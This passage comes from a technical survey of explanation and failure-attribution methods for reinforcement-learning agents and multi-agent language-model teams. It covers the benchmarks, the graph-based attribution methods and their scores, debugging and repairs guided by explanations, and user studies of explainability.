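The result of a patch also depends on the run that supplies the new value. When B and D both report an obstacle on the right, replacing B's message with one from a flight where B saw nothing has the same effect as removing it, and A still goes left. Replacing it with one from a flight where B saw an obstacle on the left changes A's vector to (0.6, 0.3), and A goes right. B's message can therefore look either irrelevant or decisive. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that results also vary with how much of the network researchers patch at once and how they measure the effect.

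More than one explanation can get a perfect score. All six rows of the first table fit both the claim that A turns away from the obstacle B reports and the claim that A adds up everyone's reports and takes the route with the lower total. Another swap can distinguish these claims by replacing B's message in flight 1 with one from a flight where B saw nothing. A then turns right because of C's report, which only the second claim predicts.

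Further swaps may not always show which explanation is right. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks so small that every candidate explanation could be listed. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and several algorithms correctly predicted the result of every interchange intervention. Researchers would need other evidence to choose between them, such as the network's weights. Taufeeque and colleagues used the Sokoban agent's weights to work out how it extends its paths.

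## Finding the agent and step behind a failure in language-model teams

Patching needs access to a network's internal values, but developers of a language-model team often have only a log of what the agents wrote. Failure attribution is the task of identifying, from the log of a failed run, the agent and step responsible. Methods that rank the steps of a trained policy can usually compare many episodes, but only a single log may be available for failure attribution.

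### Two definitions of the responsible step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the task and its usual definition in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. A mistake at step t is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action, while leaving the earlier steps unchanged, would make the run succeed. When a log contains several decisive errors, the earliest is labelled.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different definition in its April 2026 benchmark, TraceElephant. The benchmark labels the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails.

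The two definitions can name different steps, as in this invented log:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lead | Asks for a museum's average monthly ticket sales in 2019 |
| 2 | Searcher | Finds a table of sales by year |
| 3 | Searcher | Copies the 2018 column by mistake |
| 4 | Analyst | Computes the average |
| 5 | Lead | Asks the checker to compare the figures with the table |
| 6 | Checker | Approves the figures without opening the table |
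| 7 | Lead | Submits the wrong answer |

Copying the right column at step 3 would have led to the right answer, so the searcher is at fault under the earliest-fix definition. But the checker could still have caught the error at step 6, which puts it at fault under the last-chance definition. Chen and colleagues give a similar example, in which one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later fails to notice.

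Both definitions still require judgement. The lead could have prevented the error at step 1 by warning that the table covered several years, so an annotator must decide whether a vague instruction counts as a mistake. The lead could also have reopened the table at step 7, which would make step 7 the last chance to catch the error. Chen and colleagues avoid this by asking whose job it was to catch it.

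### Two errors that each cause the failure

Now suppose the question asks for the year the museum opened and its number of visitors. The searcher gives the wrong year at step 2, the analyst gives the wrong number of visitors at step 4, and nobody checks either. Correcting only one of these steps still leaves the answer partly wrong, so neither is a decisive error and no step meets the earliest-fix definition. The same problem arose with drone A, when a message from either B or D was enough to send it left.

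Whether step 2 qualifies depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues' formal version adjusts the later actions "to ensure correctness", so step 2 qualifies if that includes repairing step 4. *ReCast* (2026) instead reruns the team from the corrected step, and the analyst may repeat the error.

The last-chance definition always identifies a step, because a failed run can't continue past its final step. In this log it identifies step 2, because nobody later is responsible for checking the year. A developer who fixed only step 2 would still get a wrong answer.

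### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, has 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled most of the teams, and their 126 logs have at most 10 steps each. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team with a lead agent called the Orchestrator, and have up to 130 steps. The tasks are questions from the GAIA and AssistantBench collections and often require web searches.

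Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs. They first divided the logs among themselves and marked the labels they were unsure of, which were 15% to 30% of each expert's labels. They then discussed those cases until they agreed, and checked one another's work. The labels are therefore expert judgements about what a correction would have done, which nobody tested by rerunning the teams.

In one of three tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o read the whole log at once and correctly named the agent responsible for the failure 53.5% of the time. In another, it read one step at a time, stopped at the first mistake it found, and named the right step 14.2% of the time. Random guessing would average about 21% for agents and 12% for steps. On the longest logs, step accuracy fell to almost zero.

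High agent accuracy is easier to achieve than high step accuracy. An agent may act many times in one log, so a prediction can have the right agent but the wrong step, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out.

### Scores in late 2026

The most useful recent comparison comes from Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, who reran ten earlier methods with the same models. Their own method had the highest overall step accuracy in every setting they tested. The table puts its scores beside those of GPT-4o and the results on TraceElephant:

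| Test | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, GPT-4o, best of three methods for each score (2025) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| Who&When, CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| LongRCA, CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| TraceElephant, reading the log | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, reading and replaying | 66.7% | 33.3% |

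LongRCA has 1,140 logs with an average of 156 steps. CoLFA's prediction was within five steps of the labeled step in 36% of them. CoLFA had access to the correct answer to each task on Who&When but not on LongRCA, so the length of the logs may not be the only reason it scored lower on LongRCA.

Some of the progress since 2025 comes from presenting the log better. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps and gave GPT-4o the annotators' instructions, which raised its step accuracy on the hand-built team's logs from 6% to 24%. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) grouped consecutive steps by the same agent without adding any information, which raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on the shorter logs from 21% to 48%.

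Failures are also harder to attribute when logs omit information. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the full input it received. Chen and colleagues judged that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its logs. TraceElephant's 220 logs include the inputs, and hiding both the inputs and the descriptions of the system cut step accuracy from 30% to 17%.

### How far to trust the labels

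A wrong label can cause a correct prediction to be counted as an error. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 GAIA cases from Who&When and considered the label uncertain in 14. In seven of the 14, they found no clear error at the labelled step, and in nine, the team had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In this small sample, GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

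*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Tanjim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have no single responsible step. Three experts independently labelled every step of 289 logs and disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, an expert who expects the team to search the web first might blame a different step than one who would accept writing code first.

According to In and colleagues, models seemed bad at attribution only because earlier benchmarks accepted a single answer. Their results partly support this, because when they sampled a model several times, its answers covered many of the experts' views. But this test is also easier, since several guesses are more likely to match several acceptable answers. A developer with time to check only one step still needs the model to rank its guesses well.

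### Turning a log into a graph

A log lists steps in the order they happened, but an error spreads only from the step that produced a piece of information to the steps that used it. In the museum log, the wrong figures go from step 3 to steps 4, 6 and 7. Several methods from 2026 try to recover these paths as a graph and trace them back from the failure.

**Hierarchical causal graphs.** *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, February 2026) introduced CHIEF, which turns a team's log into a graph. A language model divides the log into subtasks and summarises what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained. It also draws edges between subtasks and between agents, linking a deviation in one to an anomaly in another. Edges between individual steps follow the data flow in the log, for example when a later step refers to an earlier variable.

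CHIEF then has the model write success criteria for each subtask and works backwards to find the subtasks, agents and steps that violated them. It rules out errors that a later step corrected, and tries to distinguish the step that corrupted a piece of information from those that passed it on. In the museum log, this should clear the analyst, who calculated the average correctly but from the wrong figures.

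In Bakish and colleagues' method, from August, a language model agent with tools searches the log and builds an influence graph. Each edge records what passed from an earlier node to a later one and how it went wrong. Another model checks the graph against the log. A reader then follows the edges backwards and moves the blame to an earlier step only if the log confirms the link.

With Claude Opus 5 on 125 of the shorter logs, step accuracy was 46.4% for the plain log, 52.0% for a simpler graph and 55.2% for the full method. Accuracy was 50.4% when the reader received the full method's graph as a single block of text, so the graph helped most when the reader could look things up. No reader was given the tools without a graph, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the tools alone. Bakish and colleagues acknowledge that they had no correct graphs to check the edges against.

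**Dependency graphs with local chains.** *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) draws an edge from step p to step q if p comes first and a language model judges that q would not have happened without p and that p would be enough to bring q about. Applied strictly, this rule misses shared causes. If two messages would each be enough to cause a mistake, as with the reports from drones B and D, neither is necessary, so the rule draws no edge from either. It also draws no edge when two messages cause a mistake only together, because neither is sufficient alone.

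DCFA then examines the chain of steps around its main suspect. It has a model write corrected versions of the steps and simulate the final answer with the first i steps corrected. The gain from step i is

gain(i) = score with steps 1 to i corrected − score with steps 1 to i − 1 corrected

where the score is the similarity between the simulated answer and the correct one. The paper defines the decisive error in cases with several joint errors as the one whose correction reduces the failure most. In the log with two errors, if only a fully correct answer earned any score, step 2 would gain 0 and step 4 would gain 1, simply because step 4 comes later. The similarity score can give partial credit, but the order still matters.

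In one real log, a web agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the Orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and an assistant made up a solution at step 12. DCFA chose step 12 because it had the largest gain. But the simulation had already corrected steps 8 and 9 before it reached step 12, so the gain does not show that correcting step 12 alone would do more than correcting step 8 alone.

**Models of error propagation.** *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, from October, presents a method called EMFA. A language model draws edges from the producers of information to its users, and a fixed rule adds any missing edge between an instruction and the reply right after it. EMFA traces back from the failed answer, then works forward to mark where an error began, spread, changed or disappeared. It searches separately for loops in which agents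 keep trying the same thing without progress. Removing this search lowered step accuracy on the shorter logs from 50.0% to 33.3%.

CoLFA relies least on a model's judgement. It uses fixed rules to link steps through recorded handoffs between agents and through distinctive numbers, identifiers or quotations that reappear in later steps. A model then picks one of the linked steps as the source of the failure, so CoLFA cannot find an error in a step that the rules left out.

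The table compares step accuracy on Who&When. CHIEF's figures come from Bakish and colleagues' list of published results, and the other figures are the highest in each method's own paper. DCFA and CoLFA had access to the correct answers to the tasks, while the influence graphs, EMFA and CHIEF did not. When given the answers, CHIEF reached 52.0% on the shorter logs.

| Method | Where the edges come from | Shorter logs | Magentic-One logs |
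|---|---|---|---|
| CHIEF | Model's judgement, plus data flow between steps | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| Influence graphs | Model's judgement, checked against the log | 55.2% | 29.3% |
| DCFA | Model's judgement | 53.2% | 24.1% |
| EMFA | Model's judgement, plus one fixed rule | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| CoLFA | Fixed rules | 54.8% | 32.8% |

These methods used different language models, and the differences between their scores are small. On the Magentic-One logs, 29.3% is 17 of 58 logs and 32.8% is 19. Scores also change when other researchers run a method. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, CHIEF found the right step in only 10% to 14% of those logs and DCFA in 21% to 31%, depending on the language model.

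### Rerunning the team

None of these five methods involved rerunning a team with the suspected step corrected. CHIEF, DCFA and EMFA use a language model to predict what the correction would have done. If those predictions reflect the same assumptions as the annotators' labels, they can match the labels even where a real correction would fail.

Ma and colleagues reran the teams, using newly collected failures because the published logs did not contain enough information to restore a run. Their system, DoVer, divides each failed run into separate attempts, proposes a faulty step in each, and edits the lead agent's plan or instructions at that point. It then restores the saved state and runs the team from there three times.

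On web-based tasks, they tested 234 such edits. They counted the suspicion as confirmed in 49 cases, where at least two of the three runs succeeded, and as partly confirmed in 16. They counted it as refuted in 46 cases, where the team followed the edit and still made little progress. The other 123 were inconclusive, often because an agent could not do what the edit required. In one case, the web agent was told to jump to the bottom of a page, but it had no tool for that and scrolled down only one screen.

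A rerun may succeed through luck or extra help in the edit, even if the suspected step did not cause the failure. Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each repair the same failure. A rerun can also fail when the suspected step was wrong. In the log with two errors, correcting only the year would still produce a wrong answer, so this test would probably rule out a real error.

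Chen and colleagues also let a model replay runs to check its guesses, which raised the number of correctly named steps only slightly, from 67 to 73 out of 220. FAMAS, an earlier method, reruns the whole task many times and looks for statistical links between actions and failure, without correcting a particular step. With access to the correct answers, it reached 41.4% step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs, the highest in Bakish and colleagues' list of published results, but only 23.8% on the shorter logs.

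### What a correct label shows

Suppose a method correctly identifies the searcher at step 3 of the museum log as the source of the failure. The developer then knows where the team went wrong and that a correct message there would have led to the right answer, but not why the model behind the searcher copied the 2018 column. It may have misread the table, lost track of the year, or received a table with the wrong headings. The searcher's written reasoning might suggest a cause, but it may not faithfully reflect how the model produced the message.

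A record of the searcher's input can rule out some explanations. If the table had the wrong headings, the model may have copied what it was asked to copy. If the headings were right, the mistake arose inside the model, and the log cannot show how. Similarly, an edge that follows recorded data flow shows that information reached an agent, but not that the agent's model used it. Testing whether the model used it would require intervening on the message.

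## Evidence from debugging and from users

Developers often want explanations to help them fix something, and several papers present successful repairs as evidence that their explanations are good. A successful repair shows that the explanation was useful, but whether it also shows that the explanation was faithful depends on what else could have led to the same repair.

### Two faults in a reward function

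CyberBattleSim is Microsoft's simulation of a computer network. An agent starts with control of one machine and earns rewards for taking over others. Yu and colleagues used AIRS, which scores steps by how well they help predict the return, to examine the agent's runs. In one failed run, AIRS gave the highest score to a step in the middle. The researchers found this odd, so they replayed the run with a random action at that step, and the agent then took over the whole network.

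In the original run, the agent had kept attacking machines it already controlled instead of looking for new ones. This led Yu and colleagues to two faults in the reward function:

- Actions had no time cost, so the agent lost nothing by repeating useless ones.
- Attacks between two machines that the agent already controlled still earned rewards.

They reported both faults to Microsoft, which by their account acknowledged them and labelled them as enhancements to the simulator. They also trained agents with corrected rewards and measured how often each succeeded in 500 runs:

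| Reward function | Chain-shaped network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.3% | 80.5% |
| With a time cost | 99.3% | 92.1% |
| Without rewards for repeated attacks | 99.6% | 78.5% |
| With both corrections | 99.7% | 92.5% |

In the random network, the time cost accounts for almost all of the improvement. Performance there fell by 2 percentage points when the rewards for repeated attacks were removed. Yu and colleagues suggest that the agent then had too few rewards to learn from, but the fall is smaller than the standard error of the difference (about 2.5 points), so it may be noise.

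In this case, AIRS identified a useful part of the run to inspect, but a much worse signal could have done the same. Suppose the agent spent 40 of a run's 50 steps repeating useless attacks. A developer who opened the run at a random step would have an 80% chance of seeing the problem. A random action elsewhere in the loop might also have freed the agent, but Yu and colleagues do not report trying one.

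The faults were also in the rewards, not in the policy network, so finding them is no evidence about which information the policy used.

### Repairing a policy at the marked steps

Other repairs change the policy itself. Guo and colleagues used EDGE, which also predicts returns from recorded episodes, to find important steps in games an agent had lost. They replayed each game 10 times with random actions at five of those steps and stored any actions that led to a win. The agent then used the stored action whenever it reached a matching state.

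The agent's win rate rose by 2.8 percentage points in Pong, 2.9 in a game where a runner must get past a blocker, and 1.2 in a third game. When four other explanation methods chose the steps, the changes ranged from −3.7 to +1.9 points. Cheng and colleagues instead resumed training from steps marked by StateMask, which learns where random actions do no harm. Win rates rose by 0.5 to 2.4 points in four games, more than with any of the three alternatives.

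Neither paper compared these repairs with repairs at random steps, so some of the gains may come from extra practice. The same is true of a repair by Yu and colleagues, who retrained a driving agent on the steps that AIRS marked and raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

Yu and colleagues also repaired a cryptocurrency-mining agent without retraining it. They took the five states that AIRS selected most often and had the agent take a different action in each. Two of the changes increased the reward and three reduced it. The action mattered in the states ranked highest, but the ranking could not be used to tell whether the agent's action there was a mistake.

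One experiment by Guo and colleagues comes closer to testing what a policy used. The runner faced an opponent that had learned to beat it by behaving strangely, such as falling over on purpose. In lost games, EDGE gave high weights to the steps where this happened. Hiding the opponent from the runner at those steps raised the runner's win rate by 35 percentage points, compared with 9 to 25 for steps chosen by other methods. This is good evidence that the runner had been reacting to the opponent, but weaker evidence that EDGE found the right moments, because hiding the opponent throughout the game might have worked just as well.

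### Repairs compared with random steps

*RICE* makes the missing comparison. Its method restarts training partly from the states that an improved StateMask marks as critical and partly from the usual starting point, and rewards the agent for exploring. In one experiment, the repair procedure stayed the same and only the choice of restart states changed. These are the average final rewards, where higher is better:

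| Task | Before repair | Random states | Marked states | Share of the gain achieved with random states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,649 | 3,664 | 86% |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,970 | 3,983 | 94% |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.11 | −2.66 | 86% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,132 | 2,139 | 94% |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 15.09 | 16.56 | 33% |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −25.94 | −20.02 | None (reward fell) |
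| Driving | 10.30 | 11.72 | 17.03 | 21% |
| Malware rewriting | 42.20 | 48.60 | 57.53 | 42% |

In the first four tasks, which involve moving simulated bodies, the choice of states hardly mattered. Comparing only the rewards before and after repair would have made the explanation seem responsible for gains that random states could mostly have produced. The choice mattered much more in the other four tasks, although the malware result is uncertain because the standard deviations (7.6 and 8.7) are almost as large as the gap between the two averages.

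The results for mining, network defence and driving are the best evidence here that a ranking of time steps is informative. They support the claim that the marked states affect the outcome and that the agent can learn by practising from them, but they do not show which inputs the policy used in those states. Random selection is also a weak baseline, since many randomly chosen states are uneventful. Comparing the ranking with a simple rule, such as restarting shortly before each failure, would be a harder test.

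A failed repair does not prove that an explanation is wrong, either. When the agent restarted only from the marked states, as in StateMask's original procedure, its driving reward fell from 10.30 to 7.62, even though the successful repair used the same marks. *RICE* attributes the fall to overfitting. Sometimes there is nothing to repair, as at drone A's fork, where A already makes the right choice. *RICE* acknowledges that restarting from such a state brings little benefit.

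### A graph of a radio controller's actions

Some explanations are themselves graphs. *EXPLORA* (Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues, 2023) studied agents that control a mobile-phone base station. Each agent divides radio capacity among three groups of users and chooses a scheduling rule for each group. A separate network compresses the measurements before the agent receives them, so methods that score the agent's inputs are scoring compressed numbers that mean little to an engineer.

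EXPLORA creates a node for every action the agent has taken and stores the bitrates, packet counts and buffer sizes that followed. Edges connect consecutive actions. A decision tree then summarises how the measurements changed when the agent changed the division of capacity, the scheduling, both or neither. Building the graph and the summary took 2.3 seconds on average, while computing Shapley values for the compressed inputs took 26 hours in experiments with at least four users.

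Fiandrino and colleagues tried EXPLORA on Colosseum, a testbed that emulates wireless networks using real radio hardware. For an agent trained to favour high throughput, throughput was steady when the agent changed only scheduling, but often lower when it changed only the capacity allocation. The researchers found the second result surprising and concluded that the agent reallocated capacity to reduce throughput. But the agent might have done so because demand was already falling. The researchers interpreted the tree themselves and report no test with network operators, so it is unclear what operators would learn from it.

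If the agent proposes an action whose expected reward is below the recent average, EXPLORA can also replace it with a neighbouring action in the graph that has a better record. These replacements improved the median bitrate by 4% and the tail of the distribution by 10%. This shows that past results help predict what an action will do, but not that the graph explains why the agent chose its actions, because the same record would be useful whatever the agent's reasons were.

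### Developers looking for planted faults

Wu and colleagues tested their influence graphs, which trace how earlier events affected a decision, with seven developers and seven users of the developers' systems. Participants worked with agents that drove simulated cars or fought battles in the video game StarCraft II. The influence-graph system gave participants sentences such as "I observed a pedestrian moving right, so I brake to avoid the pedestrian", and let them edit what the agent had seen to find out how its action changed. The baseline listed sentences from a model trained on human-written explanations.

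To test whether the explanations helped with debugging, Wu and colleagues overrode the agents' decisions at 10 time steps in each task and asked the developers to find abnormal behaviour. All 14 participants later took control of one car or one fighting unit themselves for 10 episodes:

| Result | Influence graphs | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Planted driving faults found | 87.1% | 66.2% |
| Drives completed | 90.3% | 68.4% |
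| StarCraft II battles won | 65.2% | 51.5% |

The paper's abstract gives the last two improvements as 25.1% and 16.9%, which match neither the differences between these figures nor their ratios. The comparison also favours the influence graphs, because the baseline had no interactive display. Every participant used both systems, so practice with one may have helped with the other.

Even if the gains are real, they are weak evidence that the explanations are faithful. One developer noticed a fault because the system highlighted a unit's low health while the unit was attacking instead of hiding, as it normally would. An explanation that always highlighted what a sensible player would consider could have exposed the same fault, whether or not the agent used that information.

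Participants found the influence-graph system slightly harder to understand, with a median rating of 4.5 out of 7 compared with 5 for the baseline, although they performed better with it.

### Liking an explanation and predicting the agent

Many user studies measure only preferences. Cheng and colleagues asked 41 people to watch videos of a game and choose the explanation that best matched their intuition. Participants chose StateMask's explanations over three alternatives 71% of the time for a nearly optimal agent and 59% of the time for a weaker one. Like the ratings of HEX-RL's sentences, these results are evidence that the explanations are plausible.

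*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes asking people to predict the agent's next action or identify its goal. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) describes a test in which 100 participants used explanations to identify a Pac-Man agent's goal. Participants' ratings of how easy the task was and how well they understood the agent did not correlate with their accuracy.

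*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports a similar gap for an agent that gave advice about Social Security, the US public pension system. Satisfaction was only weakly related to test scores, and people reported satisfaction even with placebo explanations, so satisfaction ratings cannot replace a test of understanding.

Explanations can still improve understanding. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), participants had to identify why an agent had run into trouble after a change to its surroundings:

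| Change | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Moving an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Obstructing an essential object | 62% | 27% |

The percentages come from groups of 37 and 33 people, and all three differences were statistically significant. The researchers knew the right answers, so this is better evidence than a satisfaction survey. But even with explanations, almost three-quarters of participants failed to identify the first cause.

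Tests of prediction also have weaknesses. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* notes that they must exclude explanations that give away the next action, since these would make it easy to predict. People may also predict correctly for the wrong reason. If B and D both report an obstacle on the right, someone who believes that drone A relies only on B will correctly predict a left turn. Asking what A would do without B's message would reveal the mistake, because that person would no longer expect a left turn, although D's message would still cause one.
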